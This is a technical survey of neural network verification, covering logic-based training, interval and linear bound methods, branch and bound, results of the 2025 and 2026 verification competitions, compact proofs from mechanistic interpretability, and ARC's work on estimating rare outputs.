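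If the guarantee comes only from verification, the important measure is how often the trained networks pass. Flinkow and colleagues tested this with small image classifiers. During training, they searched slightly altered copies of each image for the worst violation of the sentence and penalised it in the loss. After training, they attacked each network with a similar search, then ran the verifier Marabou for up to 30 seconds per image. The table shows the results for handwritten digits, averaged over five training runs. Here the sentence required the correct digit to keep the highest score under any pixel changes within a fixed limit.

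| Training loss | Attacks resisted | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No logic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gödel | 94.7% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.3% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Product | 94.3% | 0% | 0.5% |
| DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| STL | 68.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The networks trained with fuzzy logics resisted more than 90% of attacks, yet the verifier refuted the sentence for over 99% of the images, so the attacks had missed counterexamples that existed. This is probably because the gradient of a fuzzy "if" vanishes once the sentence is satisfied, which gives the search no direction to follow. The small network from the introduction also has this problem. Its output is flat everywhere outside the narrow spike, so a gradient search that starts elsewhere will not find the spike, whichever logic supplies the loss.

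QLL did best in this test, though its 46% had a standard deviation of 23 points between runs. It also did well on a sentence about clothing, which required images of garments to score higher for their true class than for any kind of footwear, and vice versa for images of footwear. Marabou proved this for 87.2% of images after training with QLL, 31.0% with DL2, 25.8% with STL and 19.0% with no logic.

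For the dice, the sentence required the network to report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. QLL reached 14.7% and STL 10.6%, compared with 6.2% without any logic. DL2 and the fuzzy logics scored between 2.9% and 5.9%, so adding the sentence to the loss brought no measurable benefit with these logics.

It is less clear that the laws of the logics explain these differences. One test used a sentence with no "and" or "or" that required the score of the correct digit to stay above a threshold. STL and QLL both reached 93.4%, compared with 24.2% for DL2 and 2.0% for training without logic. All three logics treat the comparison alike, except that DL2's loss stops at 0 once the sentence is satisfied, while the other two keep rewarding a wider margin. This difference of scale seems to account for much of the gain. Flinkow and colleagues take their results as support for shadow-lifting, but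 product logic and STL are both shadow-lifting, and neither produced any proofs in the test on digits.

The paper describes its experiments as purely demonstrative because the networks are small and the sentences simple. It also proves no bound on how badly a network with low loss can violate the sentence, so the verifier still has to check every trained network.

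## Bounding every possible output

Marabou, the verifier in those experiments, works without an interpretation of the hidden neurons. Like most verifiers, it treats the network as a program and analyzes what the program can output. The approach comes from research on programming languages, where tools can prove that a program will never divide by zero, for example, without running it on every input. A guarantee about outputs is useful even if nobody agrees on an encoding map, because a network can steer an aircraft the wrong way whatever its neurons represent.

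The guarantee is relative to a specification, which pairs a region of inputs (the precondition) with a property of the outputs (the postcondition). The most common kind is local robustness, which Marabou checked for the digit classifiers. Its region contains every image that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel. This is a box, with one brightness interval per pixel. The box contains too many images to run the network on each one, so a verifier computes an over-approximation of the outputs. If everything in the over-approximation has the property, so does every output of the network on that region.

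### Running a network on intervals

Abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on sets of values rather than single values. Arbitrary sets are too complicated to store, so the method uses only sets of a fixed shape, which form its abstract domain. The simplest useful one is the interval domain, which keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each value. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, define an abstract version of each operation in a network:

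| Operation | On numbers | On intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Add two values | a + b | [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂] |
| Multiply by a constant c | ca | [min(cl, cu), max(cl, cu)] |
| Apply an activation function t that never decreases | t(a) | [t(l), t(u)] |

Their example is a single neuron that computes σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂), where σ is the sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. If x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [0.6, 1], then 0.5x₂ lies in [0.3, 0.5] and the sum lies in [0.3, 1.5]. The output therefore lies between σ(0.3) ≈ 0.57 and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

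By the soundness theorem, if the input lies in the box, the output lies in the computed interval. The proof goes layer by layer. The input values lie in their intervals by assumption. Suppose every value in one layer lies in its interval. A neuron in the next layer multiplies these values by weights, adds them up with a bias and applies its activation function. If a value a lies between l and u, then its product with a weight c lies between cl and cu. The sum lies between the sum of the lower bounds and the sum of the upper bounds, and an activation function that never decreases keeps values in order. The neuron's value therefore lies in its interval too, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the output.

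This proof works for any weights and any number of layers, assuming exact arithmetic, but the interval may not be tight. When the computed set extends beyond the safe outputs, the network may or may not satisfy the specification, and *VeriFlow* (2024) notes that abstract interpretation does not provide a counterexample.

### Three bounds on a maximum

A very small network shows where the precision goes. The larger of two numbers is

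max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

If x₁ is larger than x₂, the neuron outputs x₁ − x₂, and adding x₂ gives x₁. Otherwise the neuron outputs 0, and adding x₂ gives x₂. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the final output.

With intervals, the difference d = x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1] and ReLU(d) in [0, 1]. Adding x₂, which also lies in [0, 1], gives an output bound of [0, 2]. The output cannot reach 2, because ReLU(d) and x₂ would both have to be 1, and ReLU(d) is 1 only when x₂ is 0. The bound is too loose because the interval domain does not record that both terms depend on x₂.

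The triangle relaxation keeps the connection between d and ReLU(d). Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU runs along the axis from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (1, 1). The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with these three corners, whose upper edge gives ReLU(d) ≤ (d + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most

(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2,

which is 1.5 when both inputs are 1. At that point d is 0, so the neuron really outputs 0, but the triangle allows 0.5 because it contains the midpoint between (−1, 0) and (1, 1).

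We get the true bound by using the smallest convex region that contains every triple (x₁, x₂, ReLU(x₁ − x₂)). One of its faces gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which holds because both inputs are at most 1. Adding x₂ to both sides bounds the output by 1. The midpoint that loosened the triangle's bound doesn't loosen this one, because the difference is −1 only at the inputs (0, 1) and 1 only at (1, 0), and the point halfway between them is (0.5, 0.5), not (1, 1).

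*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that no finite ReLU network for max always gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation, so using a different network would not solve the problem. Joint relaxations avoid it but need more computation as the groups of neurons grow, so most verifiers begin with a faster method.

### What zonotopes and linear bounds track

A zonotope records how values depend on shared sources of variation. It represents each value as a centre plus multiples of symbols ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each ranging from −1 to 1. If x lies in [0, 1], it becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε₁. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a network computes −x + x. Intervals give [−1, 1], but in a zonotope both terms contain the same ε₁, so they cancel to 0.

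For the maximum, x₁ is 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ is 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, so d is 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂. A zonotope cannot represent the bend in ReLU exactly, so it encloses the bend in a parallelogram. A new symbol, ε₃, accounts for the parallelogram's height, and the neuron's output becomes 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃. Adding x₂ gives 0.75 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃, which ranges from 0 to 1.5, the same range that the triangle gives.

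Linear bound propagation, the method used by the CROWN family of verifiers, gives each quantity a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the inputs. For the maximum, the lower bound is x₂ and the upper bound is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2.

For the small network from the introduction, y = 1000h₁ − 2000h₂ + 1000h₃, linear bounds on the neurons improve on the interval bound of y ≤ 1332. For x between 0 and 1, the upper edges of the triangles give h₁ ≤ 0.667x and h₃ ≤ 0.665x. A ReLU neuron lies above any line through its bend with a slope from 0 to 1, so we can choose h₂ ≥ 0.666(x − 0.334). When we substitute these three bounds into y, the terms in x cancel and y is at most about 445. The verifier α-CROWN searches for good slopes like 0.666 by gradient ascent. No slope gives a tighter bound here, and 445 is still far too large to be useful for a threshold of 0.5.

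### Splitting until every case is settled

Branch and bound deals with loose bounds by dividing the problem. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region and stops if that proves the property. If not, it splits the region, bounds each part and keeps splitting the parts that remain undecided, while looking for counterexamples.

One way is to split the inputs. In the small network, all three neurons are on when x is between 0.5 and 1, so no bends remain and the linear bounds are exact, giving y = 0. Between 0 and 0.25 all three neurons are off, and y is again 0. After eight halvings, the only undecided part runs from about 0.3320 to 0.3359. At its midpoint the output is about 0.98, which refutes the claim that y never exceeds 0.5. If the claim were that y never exceeds 1.5, a ninth halving would complete the proof.

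The other way is to split a neuron into two cases, on and off. For the maximum, the output is x₁ when the neuron is on and x₂ when it is off. Neither exceeds 1, so a single split proves the bound of 1 that the triangle missed. A ReLU network is linear once every neuron's case is fixed, so splitting eventually gives a proof or a counterexample. But n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, so a verifier is practical only if its bounds settle most of them in large batches.

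Whether to split inputs or neurons depends on the network. Halving input ranges works well with five inputs but badly with the 150,528 values of a photograph. PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ReLU networks.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

An annual competition, first held in 2020, compares verifiers on the same instances, each of which combines a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool solves an instance if it proves that the network meets the specification or finds a valid counterexample. The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, and the extended track contains the rest. In 2025 and 2026, all the tools ran on hardware of equal cost. The figures below come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition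 (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked tools | 7 | 13 |
| Benchmarks, regular and extended | 16 and 9 | 24 and 6 |
| Instances in the regular track | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Solved by the winner, α,β-CROWN | 2,575 (95.4%) | 3,164 (93.8%) |
| Solved by the runner-up | 2,437 (NeuralSAT) | 3,108 (Vibecheck) |

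The winner's share fell because the regular track became harder. Its share rose slightly, from 95.4% to 96.5%, on the sixteen benchmarks that were in the regular track both years, but was 83% on the eight added benchmarks. The winner solved every instance of one benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, which supplies almost a third of the 2026 instances. Without that benchmark, the winner's share would be 91%.

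The winner combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, and Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools now all work this way. They also entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without any splitting. SuperSimple proved 120 properties on a malware benchmark, compared with 121 for the winner. It proved 161 compared with 418 on the sentence classifiers, and 54 compared with 139 on the collision-avoidance networks, which gives some idea of what splitting adds.

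Vibecheck, which was new, came second. Its makers had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write it over two months, and the organisers judged none of its answers wrong.

Eight of the thirteen tools gave wrong answers in the regular track. Agate gave 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. These counts include both false proofs and claimed violations without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. SobolBox, which had the most wrong answers in 2025, samples the network's outputs and reports a property as proved if the range it finds looks safe, so its proofs are unsound by design.

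The real number of false proofs could be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can mark a proof as wrong only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances about vision transformers, while the winner proved 123. The designers of that benchmark had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. ACT's proofs may be right, but it gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks.

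In a clearer case from 2025, the verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 instances about image classifiers, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. The two must therefore have contradicted each other on at least 19 instances. The official scoring penalised none of NNV's proofs, but a second scoring, which allowed for tiny rounding differences, marked 19 as wrong.

One benchmark tests soundness directly by hiding counterexamples where attacks are unlikely to find them. The winner's one wrong answer in 2026 was on this benchmark, as were eight of NeuralSAT's. Evidently, a program can give unsound answers even when it implements a method that has been proved sound. In the longer term, the organisers want to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

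### What verifiers prove, and about which networks

The networks in the 2026 competition range from a few hundred to 138 million parameters. The table shows the winner's results on some of them.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | the advice is acceptable in a given range of situations | 139 | 47 | 186 |
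| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | variants of a sentence get the same label | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | the plan breaks physical limits only within a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 69 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | small changes to pixels keep the label | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | small changes to pixels keep the label | 18 | 0 | 18 |
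| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | small changes to pixels keep the label | 123 | 0 | 200 |

Other benchmarks involve checking whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, or whether a database component gives a larger output for a larger input. The proportions in the table partly reflect how people built the benchmarks. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers and vision transformers, the designers left out images that a basic version of CROWN could handle.

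Some of the collision avoidance properties originally took days to check, and several tools now settle all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes per instance.

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every VGG16 instance, but some of those specifications let only a single pixel vary. It left 77 of the 200 vision transformer instances undecided, even though those networks have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG16. Transformers combine values in more complicated ways than ReLU networks do, and each such operation needs its own relaxation.

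Developers can also train networks so that their bounds stay tight, though this lowers accuracy. One such network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and is proven to label 66.0% correctly even when each pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, labels 57.2% correctly, and is proven to label 35.5% correctly under changes of that size.

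These networks are much smaller than current language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG16 and about two million times as many as the vision transformers. Those transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The NeuralSAT team has begun work on an abstract domain for large GPT networks, but the competition included no such networks.

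The competition tests verifiers on language mainly through sentence classifiers. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the lists. The verifier then checks that a network with one hidden layer gives the same label throughout the box. The language model remains unverified, and a counterexample is a point in the box that need not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

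### Concepts that a specification cannot state

The main objection to this approach is that a specification has to describe inputs and outputs in numbers, and nobody can define most of the concepts people care about, such as "cat", mathematically. A verifier therefore can't be used to prove that a car will brake for every pedestrian in fog. Local robustness avoids the difficulty by starting from an image that a person has already labelled and assuming that very similar images deserve the same label. It doesn't guarantee that the network will correctly classify a different photograph of the same scene, or that the original label was right.

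Some researchers reply that a second network can define the concept. In one benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. A specification in terms of pixels would be hopeless, so the benchmark's designers put an image generator in front of the controller. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and produces the controller's input image. Two of the combined network's four inputs have an obvious meaning, so a specification can be written in terms of the aircraft's position. Several tools solved all 60 instances.

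A generator can also define a type of distortion. In another benchmark, a generator takes a handwritten digit and produces sheared versions, and the verifier checks whether a classifier labels all of them correctly. The winning verifier proved 64 of these properties and refuted the other 8. VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the specification language, makes such properties easier to write because one specification can refer to several networks.

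The reply widens what verifiers can express, but the guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. If the taxiway generator never draws wet tarmac, a proof doesn't cover wet taxiways. Someone also has to establish that the generator's images match its inputs, which again involves a concept with no numerical definition. One benchmark tries to check this with another network. A generator draws a car at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier proves that the two distances agree to within a margin. If both networks make the same error about distance, the proof will succeed even though the car is in the wrong place.

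## Proofs built from mechanisms, and estimates without proof

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN bound a network's outputs without an explanation of how the network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can sometimes work out the algorithm that a trained network has learned. Two research programmes try to use this knowledge to reason about outputs. Researchers in the first use it to write shorter proofs. Those in the second consider worst-case proof too demanding for large networks, so they aim for the best estimate that the known facts support.

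### Proving that a network finds the maximum

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task they call Max-of-K (with K = 4). Each network has one layer with a single attention head, which assigns a weight to every position and outputs the weighted average of the information at those positions. On average, the networks are correct on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

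All 151 networks use the same algorithm. The attention a number receives grows exponentially with its size, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much as the integer just below it would. The head then copies what it attends to into the output scores. Even in a close case like (19, 20, 19, 19), the 20 receives 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, and the network outputs 20. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since accuracy stayed practically the same when Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention that depends on position.

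A proof strategy has two parts, a program and an argument. The program takes a network's weights and computes a number. The argument, which people write once, shows that this number never exceeds the true accuracy for any network of a given architecture. Running the program on one network's weights completes the proof for that network, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Programs range from one that always returns 0, which gives a very short proof of a trivial bound, to one that tries every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy and the longest proof.

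The intermediate strategies use the explanation of the network and assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out. The "cubic" strategy relies on the network consisting of a few separate paths. Gross and colleagues prove that if such a network is right on certain simpler sequences, it is also right on the original sequence. For example, checking sequences like (5, 5, 40, 12) and (9, 9, 40, 12) is enough to cover (5, 9, 40, 12). These simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, regardless of sequence length.

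The "sub-cubic" strategies avoid going through all those triples. Because attention was found to depend on a number's size and barely on the last number in the sequence, these strategies can treat all sufficiently small third numbers as one group and assume the worst case within it. There are 100 sub-cubic variants, for 102 strategies in all. Gross and colleagues also tested their technique on 604 further networks, trained for various values of K.

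| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, keeping only the main component of the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about a four-millionth of the computation of the brute-force proof, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the computation by a further factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

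The last row shows how much a bound can depend on a small piece of understanding. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f + g, where f = y, g = −y + z, y lies between 0 and 10, and z lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The true minimum is −0.1. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 − 10.1 = −10.1, because it lets y be 0 in f and 10 in g. The mean+diff trick first moves the average of g over z, which is −y, from g to f. This leaves 0 and z, whose minimums are 0 and −0.1, so the bound is exact. The trick is worth trying only if someone already knows that g varies mostly with y.

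Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem to require more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. To test the second claim, they compared networks using a fixed type of proof that keeps only the main component of the attention scores. The bound was tighter where that component was more dominant, though even in the clearest case its dominance accounted for only about 41% of the variation. They call the evidence preliminary. They could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they say they gained no qualitatively new insight into the network from the proofs.

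### Small errors that must all do their worst

The main obstacle they found is what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation that accounts for most of what a network computes still leaves small remainders that look like noise. Unless a proof includes a reason why these remainders don't add up, it has to cover the case where they do.

Suppose each neuron in a network adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, in no particular pattern, and every input is off by about 0.01. If the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the sum is typically off by 0.1 × √100 × 0.01 = 0.01. In the worst case, every error shifts the sum in the same direction, and the sum is off by 0.1 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.1. After three such layers, the typical error is still about 0.01, but the worst-case bound is 10.

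This happened even in the one-layer transformer. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each close to a very simple one. Gross and colleagues replaced every matrix with its simple version and assumed that the remaining differences combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound was useless. Multiplying out the matrices would show that the differences do little harm, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a better explanation of the model won't tighten the bound in those cases.

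### Extensions since 2024

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that combine two permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network, whose symmetry ensures that the right answer outscores the best wrong one by the same margin on every input. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, and counts the real network as correct on an input if the margin is large enough that this difference cannot change the answer.

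The verifier ran three times faster than trying every input, and proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier, conflicting explanations of the same networks yielded no useful bound. The speedup is modest compared with the one for Max-of-4, but with only 14,400 inputs there is less computation to save.

Their verifier is sound whatever explanation it is given, but a false explanation produces an idealised network that doesn't resemble the real one, so the bound drops towards 0. Compact proofs are therefore an attractive way to grade explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and single out compact proofs as promising.

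*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers and keep the remainder, as a clock does with hours. Earlier researchers had described the ReLU layer of such a network by listing its output for every input, which compresses nothing. In the newer account, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues summarise it, the ReLU neurons together perform numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up thin strips. The analyst can then bound the difference between the sum and the true integral in linear time.

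In all these cases somebody had to understand the network and write the proof strategy by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of many layers as a combination of a few "features" from a shared list. If features did not interact, one could follow each of them through the network separately. The proof therefore bounds how much they do interact, and carries the error forward by the rule

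error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + (new error in this layer),

where K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference.

Under this rule, errors compound across layers. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an error at the start would be multiplied by 1,024 by the end. The paper reports useful bounds only within single layers of a small language model that writes children's stories, and its bounds for the whole network are vacuous.

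Penalizing interactions during training helps somewhat. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounts for 30% of the total input from features on average. The penalty raises this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10% without the penalty.

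### Presuming independence

Gross and colleagues suggest one solution, which is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group that funded their project, has worked on such estimates since 2022.

Mathematicians often make estimates without proof. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask how many primes lie between eᴺ and eᴺ + 1000N, where N is a billion. About one in a billion numbers of that size is prime, so the interval should contain about 1,000 primes. One can be quite confident that the answer lies between 500 and 2,000, although proving it may be computationally infeasible.

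They define a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it, and returns an estimate based on those arguments. Its guiding principle is the presumption of independence, which treats two parts of the expression as unrelated until an argument shows how they are related. Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots from √101 to √120. With no further information, each digit is 4.5 on average, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 changes it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the exact sum.

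The same reasoning applies to a neuron. Suppose its input z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of ReLU(z) is

∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

A worst-case bound needs limits on z. If z lies between −3 and 3, the bound on the output is [0, 3], however rarely z comes near 3. The value 0.399, by contrast, is an average and does not limit the output for any single input.

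To continue to the next layer, we also need the variance of the output, which is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. Let a second-layer neuron compute ReLU(h₁ − h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are two such outputs. If we assume they are independent, the difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If we also treat the difference as normally distributed, the neuron's average output is √0.682 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329.

This estimate is wrong if h₁ and h₂ receive the same z, because they are then always equal and the true answer is 0. Tracking the covariance, which measures how two values vary together, corrects this. Even if h₁ and h₂ are independent, the estimate differs from the true average of 0.282 because the difference of two ReLU outputs isn't quite normal. The sum entering a neuron with hundreds of unrelated inputs is much closer to normal, so the approximation improves with width.

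### Estimating the average of a wide random network

Cumulants make this calculation more accurate. The first cumulant of a distribution is its mean, and the second-order cumulants are its variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are 0 for a normal distribution, so they measure departures from normality. Researchers have pushed means and variances through networks since at least 1999. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend the method to cumulants of any order and analyse its error. They estimate a given network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network on any inputs.

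1. Choose the highest order K of cumulants to track.
2. Start with the cumulants of the input: every variance is 1 and everything else is 0.
3. At each layer of weights, compute the new cumulants exactly from the old ones, since weighted sums transform cumulants by a simple rule.
4. At each activation function, approximate the new cumulants by the first few terms of a series.
5. At the output, report the first cumulant.

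Cutting off the series in step 4 requires care because the error depends on the covariance. If two ReLU neurons have standard normal inputs with covariance c, the covariance of their outputs is 0.25c + 0.08c² plus smaller terms. In a network 256 neurons wide, c is typically around 1/16 for two different neurons, so the first term alone is off by about 2%. For a neuron paired with itself, c is 1, and the first term gives 0.25, while the true variance is 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate cases with repeated neurons separately. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error no longer shrank as networks got wider.

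The main theorem compares the method with sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. For width n and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². The best version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less, provided that ε² is at most about 1/n². The proof covers polynomial activation functions. Its result is an average over networks with normally distributed weights, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network.

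In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times less for four, using the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method still often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code.

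### Events too rare to sample

ARC cares most about rare outputs. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion, ordinary training and testing will probably miss it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an idealised example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold together, each of which holds for one input in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to estimate this directly, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

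Wu and colleagues tested a less artificial case, the probability that a value in the last layer of a random network exceeds 3. They gave their method about as much computation as sampling needs for 5,695 inputs. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing 0 once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The new method's error stayed under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it beat all the alternatives they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller.

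White-box methods, which read the weights, had more limited success in earlier experiments. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that they beat naive sampling, but that the best results came from importance sampling, which deliberately draws inputs likely to trigger the event and then corrects for that bias.

### Depth and training

The 2026 result applies only to untrained networks. ARC compares it to the base case of a proof by induction, with the inductive step, which would cover each step of training, still to come. Random weights keep the activations close to a normal distribution, so the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, but there are too many to track them all. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 175 million different sets of four neurons and nearly 370 billion sets of six. ARC hopes that "advice",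 updated along with the weights, could indicate which cumulants matter. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. ARC opened a public contest for better algorithms in 2026 and wrote in the announcement that its own methods break down as depth grows. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries in the first phase, on networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance.

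*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's digest of the first phase, reports a similar result. One entry reduced the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77% at layer 32, but it was still about eight times less accurate than a refined form of sampling that spaces its inputs evenly.

### Errors that an estimator should not foresee

Cumulant propagation is an algorithm for one kind of problem. A general theory would have to define what makes an estimate reasonable when it can't be proved right. Christiano and colleagues propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. By the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, the estimate you expect to hold after learning more equals your current estimate. If you expected new information to raise your estimate, you should already have raised it.

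Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a subset of Π. The corresponding requirement is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example of the digits, an estimator given only the first proof estimates the sum as 90.5. Its estimate of what it will estimate after the second proof should also be 90.5. A related requirement, error orthogonality, is that the error in the estimate of Y should be unrelated to any other estimate based on the same arguments. Otherwise, adding some multiple of that other estimate could improve the estimate of Y.

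Neither requirement narrows the search much. An estimator could satisfy the first by detecting questions about its own later estimate and returning its current one. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether this trick still works if the estimator must also respect proofs, meaning that it never gives a negative estimate for a quantity that one of its arguments proves non-negative. The requirements are also awkward to apply, because even the simplest case involves the estimator's own code.

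They therefore tried a more objective version, in which the errors must average out over a known distribution of problems and be uncorrelated with some chosen predictors. This failed in two test cases. They proved that computing an accurate estimator of the simplest (linear) form for the average product of several correlated normal variables is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

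The other case was the permanent of a matrix, which for two rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. Linear regression easily produces an accurate estimator, but that estimator sometimes gives a negative answer for a matrix of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural estimator avoids this but is not accurate in the required sense. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the objective approach is unlikely to succeed. ARC still has algorithms for particular problems but no agreed definition of the general concept they are instances of.

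### What each result entitles us to say

| Result | What it establishes | What it depends on | How it disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound bound or compact proof | the network is right on at least this share of inputs, or never exceeds this value | a correct verifier and a correct description of the network | the bound may be too weak to use |
| Sampling with a 95% confidence interval | the average lies in this range, by a method that succeeds at least 95% of the time | independent inputs from the distribution of interest | it reveals little about events rarer than one in the number of samples |
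| Heuristic estimate | this is the best guess, given these arguments | presumptions such as independence or normality | it may be wrong by any amount |

Sampling deserves more credit than this literature usually gives it. If 5,695 random inputs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,900 with 95% confidence. The 95% reflects only the random choice of inputs, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of the weights and holds for every network, including one designed to deceive. But it applies only to the distribution from which the inputs were drawn.

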